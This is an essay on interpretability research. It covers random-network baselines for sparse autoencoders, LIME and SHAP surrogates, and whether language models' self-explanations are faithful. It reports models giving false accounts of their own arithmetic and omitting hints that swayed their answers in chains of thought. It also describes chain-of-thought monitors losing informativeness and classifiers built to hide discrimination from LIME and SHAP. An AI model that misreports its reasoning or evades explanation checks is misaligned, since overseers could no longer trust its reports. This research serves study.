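The same problem affects the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool. This is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. A language model then writes a description of each feature, such as "legal terms", and the researchers score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

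In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this method to trained language models and to copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. When the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred, the scores fell to about chance. High scores therefore require some regularity in the input, but not a trained network.

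Another measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers were active across a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. In random networks, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also note that a random network still does something simple, such as preserving patterns in its input, and that the autoencoder may describe this correctly. The mistake would be to take a good score as proof that the network had learned a complex concept.

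In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. When software scored descriptions of the features, these restricted autoencoders got 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well when researchers used the features to change the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth type found 43 percent, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common.

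Some methods find little in random networks, and so pass an important test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 features in three untrained models, which found none in two of them and 11 in the third. A finding can pass this test and still be wrong for other reasons, as the title of another paper, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), indicates.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

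Random networks cannot show which of two good explanations is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A system has an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals X.

One researcher switches off part B of a model and finds that part A alone produces the right output. Another switches off A and finds that B alone does too. Each can claim to have found *the* mechanism, and preferring the simpler explanation does not help because the two are equally simple. Statisticians say the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

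If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output is 1, but someone who thinks that only B matters would have predicted 0. In the same way, setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that only A matters. Only the explanation that includes both A and B fits both results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes this into a statistical view of explanation. Researchers should state which questions about the system an explanation has to answer, which forms it may take, and how they measure its mistakes. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions:

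*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the system's answer to *q*, the answer to *q* according to *e*)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If the only question is what the output will be, "A", "B" and "A and B" all have an error of zero. If we also ask what happens when somebody sets A or B, only "A and B" has an error of zero. Researchers estimate *L* from a limited number of observations, so they should report how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations remain, they should report all of them.

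It is less clear how serious the problem is in large networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that different circuits, or sets of components, are interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which would make the choice between them fairly harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds alternative circuits that are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

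### Objections to the statistical view

One could object that these failures come from particular methods and that better methods will remove them. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the results on random language models, reports second-hand that several researchers responded in this way, accepting the results but attributing them partly to the procedure for writing and scoring the descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the general objection by noting that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is a fair answer, though it means accepting that better methods can help.

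A more practical objection is that explanations only have to be useful. If engineers can use an explanation to correct a model's errors, it may not matter whether another explanation fits equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on one task is informative only if it depends on something that will also be true of the next task. Otherwise the explanation has the same weakness as a model whose good record comes from a single hospital. An engineer who needs the explanation for only one task can reasonably ignore this argument.

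The same paper describes a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of models. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. For instance, a researcher may show that changing a component changes the output and then claim to have found the mechanism, although the output might have been the same without that component. The figure is rough because readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" differently.

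Some researchers have begun to apply the new tests to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of how further training changes a model, includes a comparison with random features, but uses only one set of them. The extra work is seldom a good reason to leave the comparison out, since many versions of it don't require retraining the original model.

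Even an explanation that passes all these tests is only about the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against treating a mechanism inside a model as a mechanism in the world, and recommends using it as a source of hypotheses to test. Suppose researchers show beyond reasonable doubt that a network detects pneumonia by responding to a certain texture in X-rays. They have explained why the network flags the X-rays it does, and they may have found a sign of the disease that doctors had overlooked. They would still have to study patients to learn whether the texture has anything to do with why people get pneumonia.

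## Can a simplified account of a model be false and still explain it?

When a bank's model rejects a loan application after a calculation too long for anyone to follow, engineers often explain the rejection with a surrogate model. This is a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and whose workings people can follow. But the opaque model doesn't work the way its surrogate does, so the surrogate is false as a description of it. (Engineers also use the word in another sense. For Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a surrogate is a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, and may be opaque itself.)

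### How LIME explains an output

Probably the best-known surrogate method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME uses only the opaque model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model. To explain why the bank's model rejected an applicant, an engineer using LIME would

1. make many altered copies of her application, for instance with a higher income or a smaller debt;
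2. run the opaque model on each copy and record the output;
3. give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real application;
4. fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs;
5. read off the simple model's coefficients, which indicate how much each input matters and in which direction.

The best fit in step 4 is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

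sum over all copies of weight × (opaque model's output − simple model's output)²

The applicant sees only the result, perhaps that her debt counted strongly against her and her income slightly in her favour.

Suppose the opaque model has a single input and computes f(x) = x², and we want to explain its output at x = 1. Copies of the input set to 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give outputs of 0.81, 1 and 1.21. The best straight line through these points is very close to 2x − 1, and it gets closer as the copies move nearer to 1. The coefficient of 2 means that, near x = 1, a small increase in x raises the output by about twice as much. At x = 1.1, 2x − 1 gives 1.2 and the model gives 1.21, but at x = 3 the line gives 5 and the model gives 9.

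The explanation also depends on where the copies are. If x cannot be less than 1, they all lie on one side. With copies at 1, 2 and 3 and equal weights, the best line has a coefficient of 4, so x looks twice as important as before, although neither the model nor the input has changed. The model also gives the same output at x = −1 as at x = 1, but the coefficient at x = −1 is −2. Two applicants with the same score could receive opposite explanations, and both explanations would be correct for small changes.

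LIME can give no importance to inputs that together completely determine a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, so the output is 1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. If all four possible input pairs have the same weight, the best coefficient for x₁ is the average of output × x₁, which is zero. The same is true of x₂. LIME's simple model therefore outputs 0 everywhere and gives neither input any importance.

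If we explain the output at (1, 1) and halve a copy's weight for each input that differs, the best fit becomes (x₁ + x₂)/3 − 1/9.

| x₁ | x₂ | Opaque model | Fit with equal weights | Fit with nearer copies weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.11 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.11 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |

The fit now correctly gives both inputs equal weight and predicts that changing either one lowers the output. But it also predicts that changing both would lower the output even further, when doing so would leave the output unchanged. An engineer could fix this by adding the product of the inputs to the simple model, but she would first have to suspect that the product mattered.

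### Must such an explanation be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that explanations like these "must be wrong", a phrase quoted by Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*. Rudin's argument is short:

1. If a surrogate gave the same output as the opaque model for every input, the bank could use the surrogate and would not need the opaque model.
2. So if the bank does need the opaque model, the surrogate gives a different output for at least some inputs.
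3. For those inputs, the surrogate is wrong about the opaque model.

Rudin concluded that people should replace opaque models used for high-stakes decisions with models they can understand directly, such as a short list of rules. She and two colleagues later wrote that modern methods can find small rule-based models about as accurate as opaque ones. Where that is true, her advice is hard to dispute, because people can follow the model itself and don't need a surrogate to explain it.

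However, the argument does not show that a local explanation is wrong about the cases it is meant to cover. Suppose a model's output is x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. If LIME explains the output at x = 2 using altered copies of that input that are all positive, it finds the line y = x, which is right for every positive number. The line is wrong only for negative numbers, which the explanation was not meant to cover. Rudin could fairly reply that an applicant who receives such an explanation usually does not know where it stops being right.

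A surrogate that is slightly wrong almost everywhere can also lead people to something true. The line 2x − 1 agrees with x² only at x = 1, but people can learn from it that x² rises about twice as fast as x near that point. Ross defended idealizations in the same way, by looking for the truths that people learn from them.

### Surrogates as idealizations

Will Fleisher (2022) defended surrogates by comparing them with idealized scientific models. According to Sullivan, he argues that methods like LIME resemble the ideal gas law because they simplify, indicate which factors make a difference, and concentrate on one causal pattern among many. In an example that fits this comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. LIME's surrogate described the classifier's calculations poorly, but it revealed what a user most needed to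 know, which was that the classifier relied on the snow in the background.

Sullivan objects that Fleisher discusses what these methods aim at, not whether they achieve it. The product of two inputs illustrates her point. A physicist who ignores the attraction between molecules in a thin gas leaves out something that hardly matters, but LIME with equal weights leaves out both inputs, which are all that determine the product.

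Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives up the requirement of truth more openly. He accepts that a traditional explanation must have true premises, but thinks nobody can meet this standard for an opaque model's individual decisions. He therefore recommends aiming for understanding, which he thinks is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but passengers understand the network better because of it. The map still has to show the right lines, stations and connections.

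Páez also thinks a focus on understanding makes designers consider their audience. A parole officer will never become a computer scientist, so an account that satisfies the engineers who wrote it may be useless to her. When he wrote, few researchers had tested which kinds of surrogate people find easiest to follow. In one study he cites, decision tables worked better than decision trees or lists of rules, but the participants were 51 business students working with very simple examples.

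Páez wants surrogates to match the original model as closely as possible and to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". He also criticizes LIME, because a user who changes the inputs and watches the outputs can form only weak generalizations. In the example of x², someone who has seen only the outputs at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 might expect about 5 at x = 3, while someone who knows that the model squares its input would correctly expect 9. Páez concludes that understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the whole model.

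It is less clear how much falsehood Páez can allow. He discusses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. The man clearly does not understand why his house burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Both judgements seem right, so anyone defending a false surrogate has to show that it is more like the engineer's physics than the story about vandals. A surrogate that attributes an applicant's rejection to her income, when the bank's model rejected her because of her address, is more like the story about vandals.

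### Sullivan's test

Sullivan offers a way to tell the two apart. She starts with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM used in 2021, which falsely assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computing time, but it did not last, because it put too much of the blame on farms and too little on motorways. The ideal gas law also contains false assumptions, so the problem with the Dutch model cannot just be that its assumption was false.

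Her test, which she calls SIDEs (for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations), has four phases:

1. State the purpose of the explanation, and check that it suits the situation. An applicant may want to understand the decision, to contest it, or to find out how to get a loan next time.
2. Choose a kind of idealization and justify it. Sullivan supposes that LIME and similar methods aim at the kind Strevens described, in which only the factors that make no difference may be distorted.
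3. Turn this aim into a rule that a surrogate can pass or fail.
4. Check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits.

An idealization succeeds if it passes every phase and the phases fit together. Sullivan considers three possible rules for the third phase. The table's last column gives her assessment of LIME and of SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

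| Rule | What a surrogate has to do | How LIME and SHAP do |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Give the same output as the opaque model for every input | They fail. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the opaque model about 85 percent of the time, and LIME often did worse. |
| Elimination | Treat inputs as irrelevant only if removing them leaves the opaque model's output unchanged | She knew of no direct test, but researchers have hidden important inputs from both methods. |
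| Prob | Satisfy another rule with more than a chosen probability | It depends on the threshold. She thinks that even 80 percent may be too low if users want to know the actual causes. |

Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) showed how to hide a classifier's discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model on altered copies of real data, which often look so unlike real data that a program can tell the two apart. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated against real people but used a harmless input whenever they received an altered copy. LIME and SHAP then reported the harmless input as the basis for the classifiers' decisions.

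Sullivan finds problems in the other phases too. LIME was meant to establish trust, but patients often trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while other people trust a decision only if they can follow the reasons. An explanation that serves one kind of trust may not serve the other. A surrogate that passes a mathematical test can still mislead a reader who doesn't know it is a simplification. Physicists usually know where the ideal gas law stops being accurate, but loan applicants aren't trained to recognize where a surrogate does.

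Sullivan applies the same test to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the decision. Their defenders say they cannot be false because they come from running the opaque model itself. Sullivan replies that somebody has to choose a few changes from many, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. If an applicant's sex made the biggest difference to a bank's decision, a list of things the applicant can change will leave it out. Sullivan accepts the omission if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision.

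Good advice must also account for how factors affect each other outside the model. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt from her savings has less debt but also less money in the bank, and the model may count both. Sullivan finds that most methods for generating such advice do not try to represent these connections. They fail her test when the purpose is advice, although they may pass when the purpose is to understand the model.

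Her results are conditional on the aim she attributes to the methods as a working hypothesis, and she ran no new experiments. The map rule also seems too strict, because the ideal gas law, her own example of a successful idealization, would fail it at high pressure. For a local method, it would be fairer to require agreement only near the input in question, and to say how near. The elimination rule is closer to what Strevens had in mind, but an engineer cannot remove an applicant's income from a model that requires a value for it. The engineer has to substitute another value, such as the average, and the result may depend on that choice.

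As one remedy, Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. This would help with the product of two inputs. SHAP starts from the average output, which is 0, and reveals the inputs one at a time. Learning that x₁ is 1 leaves the average at 0, and learning that x₂ is also 1 raises it to 1, so the input revealed last gets all the credit. Each input's credit, averaged over both orders, is ½. An engineer who saw zeros from LIME and halves from SHAP would know that something needed checking, and could settle the matter by changing one input and running the model again. Most applicants cannot do this, and Sullivan notes that several explanations at once may only confuse them.

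### The right output by the wrong route

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns fidelity, which is how often a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the system it imitates. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system produced its output. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful.

Suppose a bank's model rejects every applicant from one district and accepts everyone else. In the district, 95 percent of applicants have low incomes, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. A surrogate that rejects everyone with a low income then agrees with the model 95 percent of the time, but income plays no part in the model's decisions. An applicant who relies on the surrogate may spend a year raising her income and still be rejected.

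Palar and colleagues note that standard explanation methods often struggle with strongly correlated inputs like these. LIME can partly get around this by changing an applicant's income in a copy of her data and leaving her address alone, which would show that only the address matters. But the more freely it changes inputs, the less the copies resemble real applicants, and Slack and colleagues used that difference to fool it. A surrogate that learns only from real applicants avoids that problem, but it may be unable to separate the effects of income and address.

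In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) tried to measure how well LIME does. They wanted to give people faithful explanations without making it easy for competitors to copy the model. They trained small rule-based models on three sets of credit data. Such a model might reject anyone who satisfies at least one of its rules, for instance "income below $5,000". They then treated each explanation as a rule and applied it to people whose data they had not used in training. They counted a false positive when a person matched an explanation for rejection but the model had not rejected her.

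| Data | False positives with LIME | False positives with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 19.78 percent | 0 |
| German credit | 15.71 percent | 0 |
| Loan approval | 3.33 percent | 0 |

On the usual definition of a false-positive rate, the top row means that about one in five of the people the model did not reject matched a LIME explanation for rejection. A customer who reads "rejected because your debt is above this and your income is below that" will probably think the bank rejects everyone in that position, but with LIME's explanations this is often untrue.

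But Zhong and colleagues measured agreement with the model's outputs, so their figures concern fidelity. They also applied LIME's explanations well beyond the cases those explanations were about, and they say they had to "coerce" LIME into the comparison. The figures therefore do not show how often LIME is wrong about the person whose result it explains. They also do not show how LIME would do with a really opaque model, since the models in the experiment were short sets of rules.

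An explanation with zero false positives can also be partly false. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it includes all the conditions of some rule that the person satisfies, and they allow extra conditions. If the rule is "income below $5,000", then "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" counts as faithful. Everyone who matches the longer explanation is rejected, so there are no false positives. They add such conditions deliberately, because a narrower explanation reveals less of the model. But age has no more to do with this rejection than a witch's hex has to do with why salt dissolves, so the explanation is partly false by the stricter standard of reporting how the model reached its output. A 20-year-old who reads it might wait until her next birthday and apply again.

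### Do networks contain explanations?

Comparing outputs cannot settle which process a model used to produce them, but researchers can also study the causal mechanisms inside the model, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a neural network that handles new cases well contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that an account of the network can match that explanation more or less closely.

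Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that structure makes things compressible. The positions of an ideal pendulum over an hour would fill a long table, but one equation and the starting conditions can reproduce them all. The world has many such regularities, and they carry over into the data that networks learn from. A network can handle new cases only if it has learned some of this structure, so it must contain something that a good account can describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression is not enough for understanding, since a compressed computer file is usually no easier to understand than the original.

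"Ur-explanation" is their term for the ideal account of how a network's learned structures produce its outputs. An account is explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the final outputs agree.

The definition can be applied to the product of two inputs. One network could add x₁ and x₂, drop the sign of the result and subtract 1. Another could subtract x₂ from x₁, drop the sign and subtract the result from 1. Both networks give the correct product for all four inputs, so an account of one has perfect fidelity to the other. But when both inputs are 1, the intermediate value is 2 in the network that adds and 0 in the network that subtracts. A researcher who checks this value can tell which account is faithful. LIME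 gives no intermediate values, so it cannot be explanatorily faithful in this sense, however well its outputs match the network's.

This also shows that Páez goes too far if he means that nobody can find the causes of an opaque model's decision. Researchers can read and change any number in a network, but they usually lack a description of those numbers short enough to follow.

For such a description, researchers have to say what the numbers stand for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023). For a pattern of activity to represent that a film review is positive, it has to carry information about this, and the network has to use it, so that removing the pattern makes the network worse at its task. It must also be possible to mislead the network, for instance by inserting the pattern while it processes a negative review. A probe that reads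 the information from a layer tests only the first condition.

One objection is that networks do not literally contain explanations. For Hempel, an explanation consists of statements, whereas a network contains numbers and calculations. This seems right, but it has little effect on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which requires only that a network has intermediate values that an account can get right or wrong. We can say that the network contains a mechanism, and keep the word "explanation" for a correct account of it.

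Rudin's argument is a more serious problem, because a version of it still applies. A complete list of the network's weights would match every intermediate value perfectly, but it would explain nothing to a person who could not already follow the network. An account that people can follow has to leave things out, so it will match those values imperfectly.

Several accounts may also fit equally well, although the definition does rule out some accounts. In the earlier example, where parts A and B each copy the input, an account that mentions only A gives no value for B, so it matches less well than one that includes both. But in the network that adds, the intermediate value is both the sum of the inputs and twice the number of positive inputs, minus 2. These two descriptions always agree when each input is either 1 or −1, but they can differ for other inputs. If x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, the sum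 is 1.5, but the other formula gives 2. A defender could say that two descriptions that agree over the whole range are the same explanation in different words. That is reasonable as long as nobody uses either description to predict what the network will do outside that range.

Accounts can also be wrong in different places. One may be nearly exact for the early layers and rough for the later ones, while another is the reverse. Which is more faithful depends on how much each layer counts, and the definition does not specify this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and on the concepts they already have, and that even choosing how to measure precision involves a value judgement. They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but its uniqueness gives no reason to prefer either of two simplified accounts that are equally far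 from it. The problem also arises in practice, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found alternative circuits that could not replace one another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to leave less room for idealization than Fleisher or Páez. They want mechanistic explanations to refer to things that are really in the network, and they contrast these with accounts that use idealizations to make something easier to understand. But because they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, an account can be useful without matching the network exactly. For example, it could describe one layer as adding up the evidence that a review is positive, and ignore small corrections that other parts of the network make. Following Sullivan's elimination rule, one could check this account by switching off the parts that make the corrections and seeing whether the output changes.

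Whether a short and faithful account exists depends on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything, or at least most of what is important, in how such networks behave. They say they offer no argument for this, and they acknowledge that some networks have memorized answers or rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts. If a network had memorized 10,000 unrelated answers, a faithful account would be about as long as the list of answers. Any short account of how the network reached them would be false, however many of the outputs it got right.

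## Do language models' own explanations say how they reached their answers?

A language model can explain its own output in plain English, without a surrogate model. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation and found that the model had reached its answer quite differently.

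### Two ways to add 36 and 59

They found two parallel paths, neither of which carries a 1. One path estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what was in effect a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

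To trace these paths, the researchers replaced parts of the network with "features", each of which responds to something people can usually recognize, such as a number that ends in 9. They then mapped how the features affected one another. The last-digit feature also turned up in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as an academic citation. There, the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit.

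The evidence that the model does nothing like carrying is weaker. The map describes a more readable replacement for the network, which imitates the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. They could have missed a second process. But they also traced the longer conversation in which the model explained itself, and found the same features.

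The model's account answers "why 95?" in the sense of why we should believe the sum is 95, since anyone can check each step. The question can also mean how the model got there, and as far as the researchers could tell, the account is a false report of that. The arithmetic itself, such as 6 and 9 making 15, is correct. The account is false because the model claimed to have carried out those steps.

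This would not hurt a pupil learning to add, but it might mislead an engineer. If she believed the account, she would look for mistakes in sums that need a carry. But a bad estimate of the total's size could also cause a mistake in a sum that needs no carry, such as 41 plus 52.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written. Nobody had written down the method it used to add, which it learned because training favoured whatever computation gave the right answers.

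A language model's explanation sometimes matches how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model's written steps included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that intermediate step. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the written steps sometimes included a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted result.

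### Slipping a hint into the question

In these last examples the model wrote its reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Tracing a long chain of thought by hand would take far too much work, so most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
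3. If the model switches to the hinted option, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran this kind of test by planting cues, such as an expert's suggested answer. The models followed the cues without mentioning them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as using their reasoning to rationalize answers that came from superficial features of the question.

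In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic then tested two "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Richard Young summarizes these results in *Lie to Me* (2026).

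Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 percent of the hinted answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of its changed answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 percent, the highest. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

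Scores were lowest for consistency hints (35.5 percent) and sycophancy hints (53.9 percent). Sycophancy hints test whether a model goes along with an answer somebody suggests. Young had expected the lowest scores for hints hidden in metadata or in information about grading.

These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the explanations. A model can repeat a hint in its chain of thought without stating that the hint affected its answer, and judges have to decide whether that counts as acknowledging it. Young applied three automatic judging methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher scores in his study are therefore not good evidence that models had become more likely to disclose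 their use of hints since Chen's study.

Chance can also affect the third step, because a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint on 12 of them, for a score of 40 percent. If it would have switched on 5 of the 30 without the hint, the hint influenced only 25 answers, and the score should be 48 percent. Young used settings that make the answers as repeatable as possible, which should keep this error small.

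Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6 percent of the final texts that accompany the answers. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The gap matters to users who see only the final text, but "suppress" seems too strong. Someone who asks an exam question usually wants reasons to believe the answer, so giving only those reasons in the final text is not necessarily concealment.

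### What does it mean to leave out the hint?

A more general objection is that failing to mention a cause is different from misreporting it. Every explanation leaves out nearly all the causes of an event. A chain of thought that gives reasons for option B without mentioning the hint may be true but incomplete, whereas the explanation about carrying the 1 describes steps that apparently never took place.

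The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't entirely excuse the models, because the test is designed so that the hint makes the difference. Without the hint, the model chose C, so a text that leaves the hint out doesn't explain why it chose B *rather than C*. If the text also says that the model chose B because of some fact about chemistry, we can ask why the same fact did not lead it to B the first time. Perhaps the hint made the model look for the fact, in which case the fact is part of the explanation and the text is merely incomplete. But if the model would have found an argument for whichever option the hint pointed to, it is false that the model chose B because of that fact.

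How much an omission matters also depends on the hint. Young reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Readers have more to lose when the model omits a harmful hint, so an average over both kinds would have understated how often it acknowledged the hints that matter more.

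Another objection is that the hints are artificial. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such tests depend on a weakness that better models lose. Once a model stops following planted hints, the tests have no influenced answers to check, although the model's explanations may be no more faithful than before. The models Young tested still followed the hints often enough to provide thousands of cases. But models may well behave differently on ordinary questions than on ones with planted hints.

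*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) answers part of this objection by using no planted hints. It looks for several signs of unfaithful reasoning, including contradictory answers to a question and its reverse. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one building is taller than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, and gives a different argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and something other than the heights probably led the model to answer yes. Such a contradiction can also be an ordinary mistake, so evidence of unfaithfulness has to come from a pattern over many pairs. The study found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

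A chain of thought can also help to produce the answer. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for what comes next. A calculation that the model writes out before answering can therefore influence the answer, whereas the account of carrying the 1 could not have, because it came afterwards.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their chains of thought by cutting the chains short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. Models could often still give the correct answer. According to Young, how much the answer depended on the text varied a good deal from task to task. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may not have used the text or may have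 corrected the mistake.

A chain of thought can determine a model's answer and still leave out what led the model to write it. For example, a hint may lead the model to write an argument for B, and the argument may then lead it to answer B. Inserting a mistake into the argument would correctly show that the answer depends on the argument, and the hint test would correctly show that the argument leaves out the hint's influence.

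This question matters to developers because they use automatic monitors that read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor can be useful even if the text is incomplete, as long as the text usually contains the signs it is meant to detect. But this may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially less informative to monitors than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

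### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests check for one particular failure. Mayne and colleagues focus instead on whether explanations are useful. They argue that if a model explains its answer faithfully, the explanation should help an observer predict what the model will say about similar cases.

Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, who is also a language model, sees the case and the answer and has to predict what the first model will say about a second patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

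gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations mislead the observer.

The choice of the second case matters because predicting the model's answer may require information that the explanation doesn't give. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs. To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues took both cases from real data sets on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees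 leaving their jobs, and chose pairs that differed in at most two features.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs and used five models as observers, some of which were also among the 18. The explanations helped in every case, with an average gain of 11 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The gain varied widely by subject, from 42.8 percent for diabetes to 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

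In one of the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although under that principle it should have gone straight again. Its explanation was therefore a misreport, even though the researchers had planted no hint. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers in this way.

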